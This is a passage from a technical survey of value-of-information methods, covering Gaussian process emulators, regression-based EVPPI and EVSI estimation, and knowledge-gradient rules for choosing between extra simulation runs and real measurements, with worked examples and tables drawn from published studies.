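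To use these shortcuts, the analyst must write the payoff as a formula and rearrange it. That is possible for the malaria model but not for a reservoir simulator that runs as a closed program, so analysts turned to surrogates fitted to a model's results.

The choice between leaving a structure alone and replacing it is an exception, because the method in the 2021 reliability paper by Straub and colleagues reuses simulated failures and needs no formula for the model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure at a given input value is the overall probability of failure, multiplied by how common that value is among failures and divided by how common it is overall. For example, if a tenth of machine parts are weak, and all weak parts have a faulty weld compared with half of all parts, the probability of weakness given a faulty weld is 0.1 × 1/0.5 = 0.2. In a test with four inputs, EVPPI estimates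 from 100 simulated failures had a typical random error of 6 to 8 per cent for the three most important inputs and 22 per cent for the least important. The failure probability in that test was 0.0074, so plain Monte Carlo simulation would need about 13,500 runs to produce 100 failures, or nearly four hours at one second per run.

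## Surrogates fitted to a limited set of model runs, 2004–2020

A closed program such as a reservoir simulator gives the analyst outputs but no formula to rearrange. The analyst can still run it a limited number of times and fit a statistical curve or surface to the results. Statisticians have done this in two ways. An emulator predicts the model's output at any inputs, so it can replace the model in both loops. Regression estimates only the average that the inner loop would calculate, usually from existing runs. The two are easy to confuse because both often use Gaussian processes.

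### A Gaussian process fitted to three runs

Suppose a slow model calculates the expected failure cost of a machine part under a given load. An analyst has run it at loads of 1, 2 and 3 tonnes and obtained costs of 2, 10 and 30. A repair costs 20, so the owner should repair the part if the load is heavy enough to raise the expected failure cost above 20. The analyst wants to find the load at which the two costs are equal without running the model at every possible load.

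A Gaussian process treats the unknown costs at all loads as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. To specify it, the analyst chooses an average level μ and a covariance function, which sets how closely the costs at two loads are related. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, use a common one:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−((x − x′)/δ)²)

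Here σ is the typical distance of the cost from μ, and δ controls how quickly the correlation between costs fades as the loads move apart. The example uses μ = 14, the average of the three results, with σ = 10 and δ = 1.2, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between costs at loads one tonne apart. In practice, software estimates these settings from the runs.

The rules for normal distributions then give a prediction m(x) and a variance v(x) at any load x:

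m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

v(x) = σ² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

where y lists the three costs, K holds the covariances between the loads already run, and k(x) lists the covariances between x and each of those loads. The prediction is μ plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and μ. At 2.5 tonnes the weights are −0.15, 0.65 and 0.52, and the three results differ from μ by −12, −4 and 16. The prediction is therefore 14 + 1.79 − 2.62 + 8.37, or about 21.5.

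| Load (tonnes) | Predicted cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 21.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 8.3 |

The standard deviation is zero at the loads already run, because this model always gives the same answer for the same load. At 2.5 tonnes the prediction favours repair, but there is a 22 per cent chance that the true cost is below 20. At 4 tonnes the prediction falls back towards 14, which makes no sense for a heavier load. The large standard deviation shows that the prediction is unreliable there, and the problem can be fixed by spreading the runs over the whole range of plausible inputs.

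### Replacing the model with an emulator

Suppose the load is normally distributed with a mean of 2 tonnes and a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the surrogate's predictions over the loads gives an expected cost of 11.7 for doing nothing, whereas a single run at the mean load gives 10. The predicted cost passes 20 at about 2.43 tonnes, where the best action changes. About 19 per cent of loads exceed this, and learning the load is worth about 1.0. These averages take thousands of evaluations of the surrogate but only three runs of the model. Errors in the surrogate matter most near the load where the best action changes. Engineers who study rare failures add runs one at a time near such a boundary.

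Statisticians call a surrogate used in this way an emulator, a term that O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, explained to general readers. With several inputs, the covariance function is a product of one factor for each input. This makes it possible to calculate the inner average without an inner loop. Let x₁ be the input to learn and x₂ another input, independent of x₁, with a normal distribution of mean m₂ and standard deviation s. Averaging over x₂ affects only the factor for x₂, and the result for each run i is

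Sᵢ = √(δ₂² / (δ₂² + 2s²)) × exp(−(m₂ − x₂ᵢ)² / (δ₂² + 2s²))

where x₂ᵢ is the value of x₂ in that run. The expected cost of an action after learning x₁ is then approximately

μ + Σ wᵢ σ² exp(−((x₁ − x₁ᵢ)/δ₁)²) Sᵢ

where the weights wᵢ are the entries of K⁻¹(y − μ). The analyst evaluates this expression for each action at many values of x₁, takes the minimum each time, and averages the minima. The same runs and the same emulator serve for every input, whereas nested simulation has to start again for each one. If the distribution of x₂ does not allow an exact integral, the analyst can run the inner loop on the emulator, which costs almost nothing per evaluation.

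Oakley's *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models* (2009) developed tools of this kind for calculating an input's value to a decision, and compared them with conventional Monte Carlo sampling in a medical example. The method had already proved useful for the multiple sclerosis model, where nested simulation would have taken years. *Methods for expected value of information analysis in complex health economic models* (Tappenden, Chilcott and colleagues, 2004) reviewed several kinds of surrogate for that problem and noted that simpler ones, such as linear regression, may be easier to implement. In their work on simulation sample sizes, Oakley and colleagues warn that an emulator takes more programming than nested simulation and may not be feasible with more than 100 uncertain inputs. Each input adds another δ to estimate and another dimension for the runs to cover.

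An emulator can represent either the cost or the physical output that determines it. The MUCM toolkit's *Decision-based Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to emulators, notes that the inputs affect the loss only through the simulator's output. Emulating the output therefore lets the analyst change prices or compare other decisions without refitting the emulator. However, the exact average above no longer applies if the cost is not a linear function of the output.

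When a decision has many possible actions, the emulator needs to cover the actions as well as the uncertain inputs. In *Value of Information Analysis for Complex Simulator Models* (2020), Myklebust, Eidsvik and colleagues studied whether the operator of an offshore wind farm should pay for better information on how often its turbines fail. The operator chooses a fleet of maintenance vessels and a number of technicians, and a large simulation of long-term energy production predicts the profit. Simulating every fleet at every failure rate would take too long, so Myklebust and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to profit as a function of the operator's choices and the uncertain inputs.

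Some surrogate methods simulate in batches and use the expected improvement to approximate the value of information. The expected improvement is the average amount by which an option's true profit exceeds the best profit so far, with shortfalls counted as zero. For a Gaussian process, it has the same formula as the value of a trial with normal data. Suppose one fleet has a predicted profit 1 million below the best so far, with a standard deviation of 2 million. Its expected improvement is 2 × 0.198, or about 0.4 million. Another fleet is 0.2 million below the best, with a standard deviation of 0.1 million. Its expected improvement is less than 1,000, so the first fleet is the better one to simulate.

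### Estimating the inner average from runs already made

Health economists usually run the model on thousands of sets of inputs drawn from the prior to show how uncertain its results are, which they call a probabilistic sensitivity analysis. This produces the same table of simulated costs used to estimate the EVPI. Strong and colleagues showed that the table is also enough to estimate the EVPPI of any group of inputs.

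Each row in the table for the machine part gives the state of the metal, the state of the weld and the cost of doing nothing. The analyst can find the expected cost for poor metal by averaging over the rows that have it, which gives about 50. These rows already contain faulty and sound welds in the right proportions, so this average estimates the inner average. The cost is 0 in every row with good metal. The owner therefore repairs the parts with poor metal, and the value of learning about the metal is about 6, as before.

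With 1,000 rows, about 500 have a faulty weld. Their average cost has a standard error of 40/√500 = 1.8, so the estimated value of learning about the weld is about 0.36 too high on average. Nested simulation with 100 inner draws overstated it by 0.8 and needed 100 runs for every outer draw. Reusing the rows gives a smaller bias from fewer runs because the average uses about 500 rows instead of 100.

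If an input is continuous, no two rows have exactly the same value, so the analyst fits a curve through the costs. For any row, the cost of an action can be split into two parts:

c(a, x) = g(a, x₁) + ε

where g(a, x₁) is the expected cost of action a once x₁ is known, and ε is the rest. Because g is the average cost at that value of x₁, the average of ε there is zero. The simulated costs are therefore noisy observations of g, and regressing them on x₁ recovers it. Ordinary regression has noise because measurements are imperfect. Here the "noise" is the effect of the inputs that the analyst is not going to learn, which is exactly what the inner loop averages out.

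Writing ĝ for the fitted values, the estimate is

EVPPI ≈ min over a of average[ĝ(a, x₁)] − average[min over a of ĝ(a, x₁)]

with both averages taken over the rows of the table. Strong and colleagues use fitted values in both terms because their errors partly cancel. Only the differences between actions matter, so two actions need one regression and three need two.

The regression must not impose a particular shape on g. One option is a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve for each input of interest. Each curve is made of short cubic pieces joined end to end, with a penalty for excessive wiggling. Strong and colleagues give the whole calculation in four short steps of code for R, a free statistical language.

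The other option is a Gaussian process with a "nugget" added to the diagonal of K to represent the noise, so the fitted curve no longer passes through every point. If the three results in the load example each contained noise with a standard deviation of 5, the fitted costs would be 4.0, 11.6 and 26.1 instead of 2, 10 and 30.

Strong and colleagues tested both options on two versions of the two-drug model, one with correlated inputs and one that follows patients through 20 periods. The EVPI is £1,047 in the first and £775 in the second. The table gives EVPPI estimates in pounds per patient, with standard errors in brackets. The reference values come from very long calculations, and every other row uses 10,000 model runs.

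| Method | Two-drug model: response rates | Two-drug model: duration of response | 20-period model: response rates | 20-period model: movement between health states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 248 | 536 | 68 | 417 |
| Nested, 100 × 100 | 223 (49) | 502 (87) | 77 (22) | 363 (72) |
| Nested, 1,000 × 10 | 352 (25) | 583 (32) | 228 (15) | 468 (26) |
| Additive model | 235 (16) | 541 (15) | 63 (10) | 410 (10) |
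| Gaussian process | 234 (17) | 541 (16) | 62 (10) | 408 (10) |

Nested simulation needed about ten million runs to match the accuracy of the regressions. At one second a run, that would take 116 days, compared with under three hours for the regressions. The regressions are least reliable for inputs with a low value of information. In the 20-period model, a standard error of £10 is 16 per cent of the £63 value of information on response rates, but only about 1 per cent of the EVPI, so it would rarely change which inputs look important.

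Unlike nested simulation, the method also does not require the analyst to sample the other inputs given x₁ when inputs are correlated, because the rows already contain the correlation. Nor does it require the model itself, so someone who has only the table of results can do the analysis. By contrast, Strong and colleagues point out that an emulator of the whole model typically still requires two loops and sampling from the same conditional distributions.

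Regression saves the most computation for microsimulations. Strong and colleagues describe a typical case with 1,000 outer draws, 1,000 inner draws and 10,000 simulated patients per inner draw, which would take 10 billion patient-level evaluations. If too few patients are simulated for each set of inputs, the random differences between them add to ε, and the regression averages them out before an action is chosen. In later work on EVSI, Strong and colleagues conclude that one patient per set of inputs is enough if patients do not affect one another. A table with one patient per row would be much noisier, so it would need more rows for the same precision.

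### Regressing on simulated data

Regression can also estimate a study's EVSI, which is often even slower to calculate by nested simulation. Strong, Oakley and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information*, mention one published analysis for which nested simulation would have taken 37.5 days. In their method, the analyst simulates the study's data from the inputs in each row of the table of runs, and adds a column containing a summary of those data, such as the proportion of patients who respond. The analyst then regresses the costs on the summary instead of on the inputs, and puts the fitted values into the same formula.

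For the machine part, the analyst simulates a 90%/10% test result for each row. Among 1,000 parts, about 90 weak and 90 sound ones test positive, and their average cost of doing nothing is 50. About 10 weak and 810 sound parts test negative, with an average cost of 1.2. The analyst gets the same expected costs as before without using Bayes' rule. Because the inputs were drawn from the prior and the results from the likelihood, weak and sound parts with the same test result occur in their posterior proportions.

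Strong and colleagues tested the method on a choice between standard care and a new treatment that prevents a serious event but has side effects. They estimated the value of an observational study of side effects in 60 patients, a study of quality of life in 100 patients, and a randomised trial with 200 patients in each arm. The table gives the estimates in dollars per patient, with standard errors in brackets.

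| Study | EVPPI of the input studied | Nested simulation, 10 billion runs | Regression, 10,000 runs | Regression, 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 6,280 | 5,569 (11) | 5,334 (130) | 5,580 (13) |
| Quality of life | 2,090 | 1,886 (4) | 2,047 (163) | 1,861 (16) |
| Randomised trial | 3,890 | 3,031 (8) | 3,117 (137) | 3,035 (13) |

Nested simulation took 4.9 days on average, and the regression with a million runs took eight seconds. A faster method that Ades, Lu and Claxton published in 2004 gave a value of $3,245 for the randomised trial, about 7 per cent too high. It assumes that the trial's estimate of the treatment effect is normally distributed, but the distribution is clearly skewed because on average only about nine of the 200 patients on the new treatment have the event.

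The regression's error relative to the value is largest for the quality-of-life study. Uncertainty about side effects and treatment effect contributes more to the variation in cost than quality of life does, and all of that variation is noise in this regression. The regression needs about 16 times as many rows to match the precision of the Ades method for this study.

Strong and colleagues recommend summarizing the study data with one estimate for each input that the study would inform, such as the observed odds ratio for a trial of a treatment effect. A summary that leaves out useful information lowers the estimated value. If the owner runs the 60%/40% test three times, counting the positives gives the correct value of 0.58. If the summary records only whether most of the results were positive, the probability of a weak part rises no higher than 0.17, and the estimated value is zero. Blackwell's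 theorem implies that a summary can never raise the value, because someone who has the full data can always work out the summary.

Survival data are harder to summarise because many patients are still alive when the study ends. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (Vervaart, Strong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the value of longer follow-up in an ongoing trial, with 200 patients in each arm observed for 12 months so far. The decision depends on average survival over 20 years, and four survival curves could plausibly extend the data that far. The analyst weights each curve by how well it fits the first 12 months. For each row, they draw a curve according to the weights, then its parameters, and then the deaths during the extra follow-up under that curve.

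Vervaart and colleagues found that regression agreed well with nested simulation in both of their artificial examples. Nested simulation became extremely slow once it included uncertainty about the curve, because each simulated set of deaths changes the weights as well as the parameters. They find regression generally more practical than other approximations.

### Larger groups of inputs

An additive model is quick to fit because it assumes that each input affects the cost separately. If the inputs interact, the regression needs a term for every combination of their basis functions, the simple curves that make up each spline. With five basis functions for each input, five interacting inputs need 3,125 coefficients and six need 15,625, more than the 10,000 rows of a typical table. Strong and colleagues recommend a Gaussian process for larger groups of inputs. Fitting one requires inverting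 a matrix with one row and one column for each model run, which takes about a thousand times as long with ten times as many runs.

*Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2016) reduces this computation with a method from spatial statistics. The method first compresses the inputs of interest into two coordinates, chosen to retain as much information about net benefit as possible. It then treats each model run as a point on a map and its net benefit as a measurement at that point, like rainfall at a weather station.

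This method covers the map with small triangles and estimates the surface at their corners. Each corner is directly related only to its neighbours, so most entries in the matrix relating the corners are zero, and the computing time grows roughly with the number of runs to the power 1.5 instead of 3.

On a model of influenza vaccination with 1,000 runs, the fast method took 7 to 11 seconds for groups of 5 to 16 inputs. The ordinary Gaussian process took 17 seconds for 5 inputs and 470 seconds for 15. Heath and colleagues compared all three methods with the reference values, using 10,000 runs of the correlated two-drug model. The table gives estimates in pounds, with computing time in seconds in brackets.

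| Inputs to learn | Reference | Gaussian process | Additive model | Fast Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rates (2 inputs) | 248 | 274 (375) | 277 (0.8) | 278 (41) |
| Response rates and quality of life (4 inputs) | 841 | 861 (367) | 862 (98) | 856 (48) |
| Duration of response (2 inputs) | 536 | 549 (390) | 546 (0.3) | 549 (43) |

All three estimates for response rates are 10 to 12 per cent too high. They differ from one another by only £4, but the same regressions on Strong and colleagues' own 10,000 runs gave estimates of about £235. The random choice of runs therefore affected the estimates much more than the choice of regression did, so making more runs is a better first step than trying a more elaborate fit. For two inputs, the additive model gives almost the same answer in under a second.

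Heath and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no reference value. The estimated EVPPI should never fall when the analyst adds inputs to the group, because learning about more inputs cannot reduce the value of the information. The ordinary Gaussian process failed this check for a group of ten inputs to the vaccine model. Heath and colleagues had estimated its settings from only 500 of the 1,000 runs to save time, and using all 1,000 removed the error.

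The other check is to treat every input as one to be learned and compare the result with the EVPI, which comes directly from the table. For the vaccine model, the fast method gave 2.51 against an EVPI of 2.52, even though it had compressed 62 unknown quantities into two coordinates. For the two-drug model, it gave 2,080 against 2,100. Two coordinates will not always hold enough information, and the estimate may then be wrong. For the larger groups of inputs, the fast method's estimates were up to 3 per cent below those of the ordinary Gaussian process.

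### Other ways to value a study

Regression gives the EVSI for one study design at a time, and some designs produce data that are hard to summarise. Three other methods avoid one or both of these problems.

Importance sampling keeps the table of runs and, for each simulated result, weights each row by the probability of that result given the row's inputs. If a test is positive for 90% of weak parts and 10% of sound parts, a positive result gives each weak part a weight of 0.9 and each sound part a weight of 0.1. With 100 weak and 900 sound parts, the weights total 90 for each group, so the weighted average cost is again 50. The method needs a formula for the likelihood but no summary of the data.

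The weighted average is imprecise when a study is very informative, because few rows are consistent with any one result. If a study measures one input with an error a quarter as wide as the prior, and the result falls in the middle of the prior, the weighted average is about as precise as one from a third of the rows. If the study measures five independent inputs this well, 10,000 rows give only about as much precision as 44.

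Moment matching starts from the fitted values of an EVPPI regression, which show how the expected cost would vary if the study revealed the inputs exactly. A real study reveals less, so the expected cost varies less. Moment matching reproduces this smaller variance by shrinking the fitted values towards their average. In the manufacturer's example, the expected gain has a variance of 4 with perfect information and 2 after four trial batches. Multiplying each fitted value's distance from the average of 1 by √(2/4) gives the correct EVSI of 0.20.

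*Quick & clean VoI* (Baio, 2018) presents moment matching as an alternative to brute-force simulation of the EVSI. The analyst still has to sample from the posterior and run the model to find the variance that would remain after the study, but only for a few dozen simulated data sets instead of thousands. The method assumes that shrinking the distribution changes its width but not its shape, which is doubtful for a small study that can produce only a few different results.

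The Gaussian approximation treats existing knowledge as if it came from n₀ earlier observations. A study of n observations then removes a share n/(n + n₀) of the prior variance. One trial batch has an error variance of 16 and the prior variance is 4, so the manufacturer's n₀ is 4, and four batches remove half the prior variance. Once the analyst has n₀, estimating the value of any other study size takes almost no extra computation. The method is similar to Chávez and Henrion's adjustment for imperfect information, but it uses a flexible regression instead of their straight lines. It is exact for normal data and a normal prior, and least reliable for small studies of rare events or strongly skewed inputs.

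| Method | New model runs | What the analyst needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on simulated data | None | Simulated data and a good summary | Loses value if the summary loses information |
| Importance sampling | None | A formula for the likelihood | Few useful rows when the study is very informative |
| Moment matching | A few dozen inner loops | Samples from the posterior | Assumes that only the spread changes |
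| Gaussian approximation | None | An estimate of n₀ | Assumes roughly normal behaviour |

*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2020) compared four such methods on three published health models. All four gave estimates similar to those from nested simulation, in minutes or hours rather than weeks. The best method depended on the problem, for example on whether the analyst wanted to compare many sample sizes or had a slow model. Three models is a small sample, and any of the methods could still fail on an unusual study design, so it is sensible to check an important result with a second method.

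Software has made such checks easier. Jackson and colleagues provide voi, a general-purpose R package that estimates the EVPPI and EVSI using only a sample of model inputs and the corresponding outputs. They illustrate it with a model that predicts how many strokes a city would avoid each year if it halved air pollution from transport. The 95 per cent interval for that number is 118 to 806. Four of the model's inputs describe the curve that relates pollution to strokes, and they are strongly correlated. Jackson and colleagues treat these inputs as one group because any study of the curve would inform all four.

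### Too few runs, or the wrong ones

Regression takes little computing time only if the model runs already exist. Ten thousand runs of the multiple sclerosis model, at seven seconds each, take about 19 hours, but ten thousand runs of a one-hour model take 417 days on one computer. An emulator can work with far fewer runs because it uses every input to explain the differences between them. Regression on one or two inputs treats the effect of all the others as noise and needs many runs to average it out. An emulator is the better choice for a one-hour model with a few important inputs, since 200 planned runs would take about eight days. For a model that takes seconds and has a hundred inputs, regression is easier and safer.

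Both approaches need checks on the fit. Strong and colleagues recommend plotting the residuals, the differences between the simulated and fitted values. If the residuals form a U or an S, the curve has missed part of the relationship and the estimate is biased. Unequal scatter matters less, because the EVPPI depends only on the average at each point. More runs do not correct a curve that is too inflexible. Multilevel simulation avoids this problem because it keeps an inner loop instead of fitting a curve.

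Both approaches work poorly when failures are rare. In the fatigue crack problem, a table of 10,000 runs contains only about 92 failures, too few to show reliably which action is better now. A regression on the initial crack size would have even fewer failures at each size.

An emulator of the cost would smooth over the sudden jump from 0 to 1,000,000 when the part fails. It is better to emulate the crack size, which changes gradually with the inputs, and use the prediction to work out whether the part fails. This emulator has to be accurate near the failure boundary of 50 mm, but fewer than one in a hundred sets of inputs drawn from the prior produce a crack that large, so most runs at inputs drawn this way would do little to improve its accuracy there.

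## Choosing between another model run and another real measurement, 2008–2021

An analyst who draws every set of inputs from the prior commits to all the model runs before seeing any results, and many of those runs turn out not to affect the decision. The analyst can instead decide on each run as they would on a laboratory test. A run takes computing time and its result is unknown beforehand, and it is worth making only if the result could change which action looks best. The EVSI formula applies, with the run's output in place of the measurement.

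### The value of one more run

Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik studied a rule of this kind in 2008 and called it the knowledge gradient. They had in mind simulations with random output, where one run gives only a rough estimate of an action's expected cost. For each run the analyst could make next, the knowledge gradient is

min over a of μ(a) − E[min over a of μ′(a)]

where μ(a) is the predicted expected cost of action a now, and μ′(a) is the prediction after the run. The analyst makes the run with the largest value, updates the predictions and calculates again. Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach to Simulation Selection*, trace this greedy rule to Gupta and Miescke (1996).

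Suppose the operator of a fleet of machines is choosing between two maintenance plans. A simulation of random breakdowns estimates what each plan costs, and the output of a single run has a standard deviation of 20.

| Plan | Predicted cost | Standard deviation of the prediction | Value of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0.45 |
| B | 104 | 20 | 3.9 |

For plan B, the prediction and the noise in one run both have a variance of 400, so the new prediction will lie halfway between 104 and the run's output. The operator will switch to B if the output is below 96, which has a 39 per cent chance of happening. Before the run, the new prediction has a standard deviation of 400/√(400 + 400) = 14.1, so the normal formula gives the run a value of 3.9. A run of plan A would move its prediction by only about 100/√(100 + 400) = 4.5, so it is worth much less. The operator should therefore simulate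 B, even though it looks like the worse plan.

If the output is 84, the prediction for B falls to 94 and B becomes the better plan. A second run of B is then worth 1.1 and costs 1, so the operator makes it. If the second run gives 94, the prediction stays at 94 but becomes more certain. A third run is then worth only 0.45, so the operator stops and adopts plan B.

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik extended the rule in 2009 to actions whose costs are related, where a run of one plan also changes the prediction for the other. If the errors in the two predictions have a correlation of 0.5, a run of B is worth 2.5 instead of 3.9. A run of A is worth nothing, because any result would move both predictions by the same amount and leave the gap between them at 4.

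Pearce and Branke (2017), in *Efficient Expected Improvement Estimation for Continuous Multiple Ranking and Selection*, apply the same idea when the best action varies with conditions, as when a factory wants the best scheduling rule for each state of the shop floor. The value of a run is its expected improvement averaged over all conditions, weighted by how common each condition is. In their tests, using this average led to significantly better choices than a version that takes less computation but counts only the improvement under the condition simulated.

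### When to stop simulating

The operator stopped when the next run was worth less than it cost, but computer time is rarely the only cost. A manager who keeps simulating a new factory design also delays the income from the factory. Chick and Gans include both costs in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, where each run has a direct cost and takes time, and the manager discounts the project's value for the delay. The manager can stop simulating at any point and either build the project or drop it.

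In the main example, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, a run takes 20 minutes, and the project's simulated value has a standard deviation of $10 million from run to run. The table shows how long the manager should simulate before building the project, given the average result so far. The chance of a loss is the probability that the project's true expected value is below zero when the manager stops, assuming there is no charge for computer time.

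| Average simulated value | Stop after, if runs cost only time | Chance of a loss | Stop after, if each run also costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.7 hours (14 runs) | 0.01% | Slightly less |
| $1 million | 9.2 days | 0.5% | 6.3 days |
| $100,000 | 274 days | 8% | 44.2 days |

No single significance level fits all three rows. Delaying a project that looks very valuable loses a lot, so the manager stops early, although the evidence has to be strong for so few runs to show such a high value. Delaying a project that looks barely worthwhile loses little, and the manager can also accept a larger chance of error because the likely loss from a mistake is small.

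Charging $3 an hour for the computer, or $1 a run, matters most for the least valuable projects. Each run's 20-minute delay costs about $3.80 for a project worth $1 million but only 38 cents for one worth $100,000, so the computer is the larger expense for the smaller project. The charge also limits the number of runs. After 5,120 runs, or 71.1 days, the manager should stop whatever the average is, and build the project if it is positive.

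Chick and Gans also ask whether to build the simulator at all. Suppose it would take three months and $250,000 to develop, and the manager's prior for the project's value has a mean of $4 million and a standard deviation of $5 million. Perfect information would be worth about $600,000. The delay costs a little over $100,000. Subtracting this and the development cost leaves roughly the $250,000 gain that Chick and Gans report for building the simulator. If the prior mean is zero, the gain is $1.7 million. If it is above $5.1 million, the manager should go ahead with the project without simulating.

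Once the simulator exists, compared with simulating for a fixed 60 days, being free to stop at any time adds $25,000 when a project's prior mean is zero and $55,000 when the prior mean is $4 million. These amounts are 1.5 per cent and 22 per cent of the gain from simulation, respectively.

### Spending on computing to save experiments

Simulation can't remove uncertainty about a model's real-world inputs. A manager can run a factory model a million times without learning how many orders will arrive next year. Some of the budget may therefore be better spent on real data, and the two kinds of spending can partly replace each other.

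In *Resource-Constrained Optimal Experimental Design*, DeGennaro and Alexander (2020) choose experiments by the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU), the expected loss from having to act without knowing the true state. This is the expected opportunity loss of the prior-optimal action, so it equals the EVPI. The analyst chooses the experiment that leaves the smallest MOCU on average. For the machine part, the MOCU is 8 before any test and averages 2.6 after the 90%/10% test. The reduction, 5.4, is the EVSI, so when experiments cost the same, ranking them by this method or by EVSI gives the same order.

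Calculating it takes the cost of every action in every possible state. In the main test there are 64 of each, so the full table has 4,096 entries, each of which could be a slow model run. DeGennaro and Alexander made the problem hard for a surrogate by placing the best design for the true state in a small, isolated dip in the cost. They compared three approaches, repeating each 128 times:

- the full table of 4,096 entries
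- a Gaussian process fitted to 48 entries
- a Gaussian process fitted to 32 entries, with up to 16 more added near the states that the experiments had made likely

Knowledge of the true state improved at almost the same rate with all three, but they led to different designs because the surrogates described the costs poorly around the dip. After about 100 experiments, the surrogate with added entries led to better designs than the fixed one. But after 256 experiments it was only as accurate as the full table was after roughly a tenth as many. DeGennaro and Alexander found the same trade-off when choosing the frequency at which to shake a chain of 16 masses joined by springs of uncertain stiffness.

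They conclude that the surrogate is preferable when computing is more expensive than experimenting, and the full table when computing is cheaper. By their figures, the full table takes about 4,050 more model runs than the surrogate and saves about 230 experiments, so it is cheaper if an experiment costs more than about 18 runs. For a model that takes an hour, 4,050 runs would occupy one computer for 169 days. The comparison includes nothing between 48 entries and 4,096, and a surrogate fitted to several hundred might have come close to the full table with much less computing.

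### Comparing a run and a measurement on one scale

An exchange rate calculated after the experiments cannot help plan them. DeGennaro and Alexander suggest that a future method should account for the relative cost of experiments and computing. Ungredda, Pearce and Branke (2020), in *Bayesian Optimisation vs. Input Uncertainty Reduction*, propose a way to do this, choosing one model run or measurement at a time. Earlier researchers had mostly taken the input data as given or used statistical tests to decide whether to collect more. According to Ungredda and colleagues, Freimer and Schruben (2002) simulated both ends of an input's confidence interval and recommended more data if the outputs differed significantly. Such a test does not show whether the difference would change the best action.

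The new method keeps two descriptions of what the analyst knows. One is a Gaussian process that predicts the model's output for any action and any value of the uncertain input. The other is a probability distribution for the input's true value. Averaging the predictions over this distribution gives each action's predicted expected cost, and L is the lowest of these (Ungredda and colleagues maximise performance instead). A model run improves the Gaussian process and leaves the distribution alone, while a real observation does the opposite. Either can lower L, so the analyst scores both in the same way:

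score = E[L now − L after the purchase] / price of the purchase

For a model run, the expectation has an exact formula once the analyst limits the actions to a finite list. For a real observation, the analyst simulates many possible readings, updates the input's distribution for each one and recalculates L. The analyst then chooses the option with the higher score, and repeats until the budget runs out. In one illustration, the best model run scores 0.030 and a real observation 0.019, so the analyst runs the model. If a run had cost twice as much, its score would have been 0.015 and the analyst would have collected data instead.

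The values are further apart for the machine part under an uncertain load, with its three model runs. Learning the load is worth about 1.0. Another model run is worth less than a millionth, because the expected cost of leaving the part alone is 11.7 and no plausible result would raise it to 20, the cost of repair. The owner should therefore measure the load before running the model again, at almost any prices. But the scores only rank the purchases. If the measurement costs 5, its score of 0.2 is still the highest, but the owner loses money by buying it. An owner who can keep the unspent budget should stop when every score is below 1.

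Ungredda and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated functions with one or two uncertain inputs. Each run or observation used one unit of a budget of 100. For comparison, they used a fixed part of the budget to collect data first and the rest for runs chosen by the knowledge gradient. Over 100 repetitions, the new method did about as well as the best fixed split, which an analyst would not normally know in advance. The best split put less of the budget into data when there were two uncertain inputs. Ungredda and colleagues suggest that the surrogate then has a larger space to cover and needs more runs.

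Their other test concerns a newspaper seller who pays 3 for each copy, sells it for 5 and does not know the average demand. With a budget of 50, buying more than 30 sales records left too little for simulation and gave worse results, and the new method consistently bought 30 or fewer. The true average is 40. If the prior for it was uniform from 0 to 100, as in the previous test, the best stock without any sales records is also 40, within about one copy of the true optimum. The example may therefore understate how much real data can matter.

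The method suits models with several uncertain inputs for two reasons. If the surrogate shows that an input has no effect on the output, the method assigns no value to data about that input. Ungredda and colleagues also prove that the method finds the best action when the budget is unlimited and the list of actions is finite. The proof does not establish how well the method performs with a budget of 50, and tests in which runs and observations have equal prices are weak evidence of how it performs when one observation costs as much as a thousand runs.

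### What a one-step rule misses

The knowledge gradient and the scores are both calculated as if the analyst had to act immediately after one purchase. As with the weak tests of the machine part, one purchase can be worth nothing while several together are worth a lot. Chick and Frazier measured the resulting loss for a choice between a known reward of 0 and a system whose reward is uncertain. Each run costs 1, and its output has a standard deviation of 100,000. The table gives the average number of runs and the average reward minus their cost, for two priors with a mean of 0.

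| Stopping rule | Prior standard deviation 100,000: runs | Reward | Prior standard deviation 10,000: runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the next run only | 6.9 | 38,784 | 10.5 | 1,474 |
| Value of the best batch of runs | 29 | 39,736 | 137 | 3,219 |
| Optimal | 64 | 39,797 | 322 | 3,405 |

With the narrower prior, the one-step rule loses 57 per cent of the attainable reward. Suppose that after ten runs the system's predicted reward is 2,500. One more run will move this prediction by about 900, so it is very unlikely to take it below 0. The run is worth 0.8 and costs 1, so under the rule the analyst stops. Yet there is a 40 per cent chance that the true reward is negative, and a hundred more runs would be worth about 1,560 and cost 100.

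The batch rule avoids most of this loss. The analyst finds the highest average gain per unit of cost across batches of every size, makes a single run if that gain exceeds 1, and then recalculates. The calculation is still quick, and the loss falls to about 5 per cent.

*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* points out that when there are many candidates, it can also be better to ignore some of them. Suppose 100 designs have the same prior, with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in a run has a standard deviation of 10. Running each design once is expected to find one that is 0.25 better than average. Running only ten of the designs, ten times each, is expected to find one that is 0.46 better.

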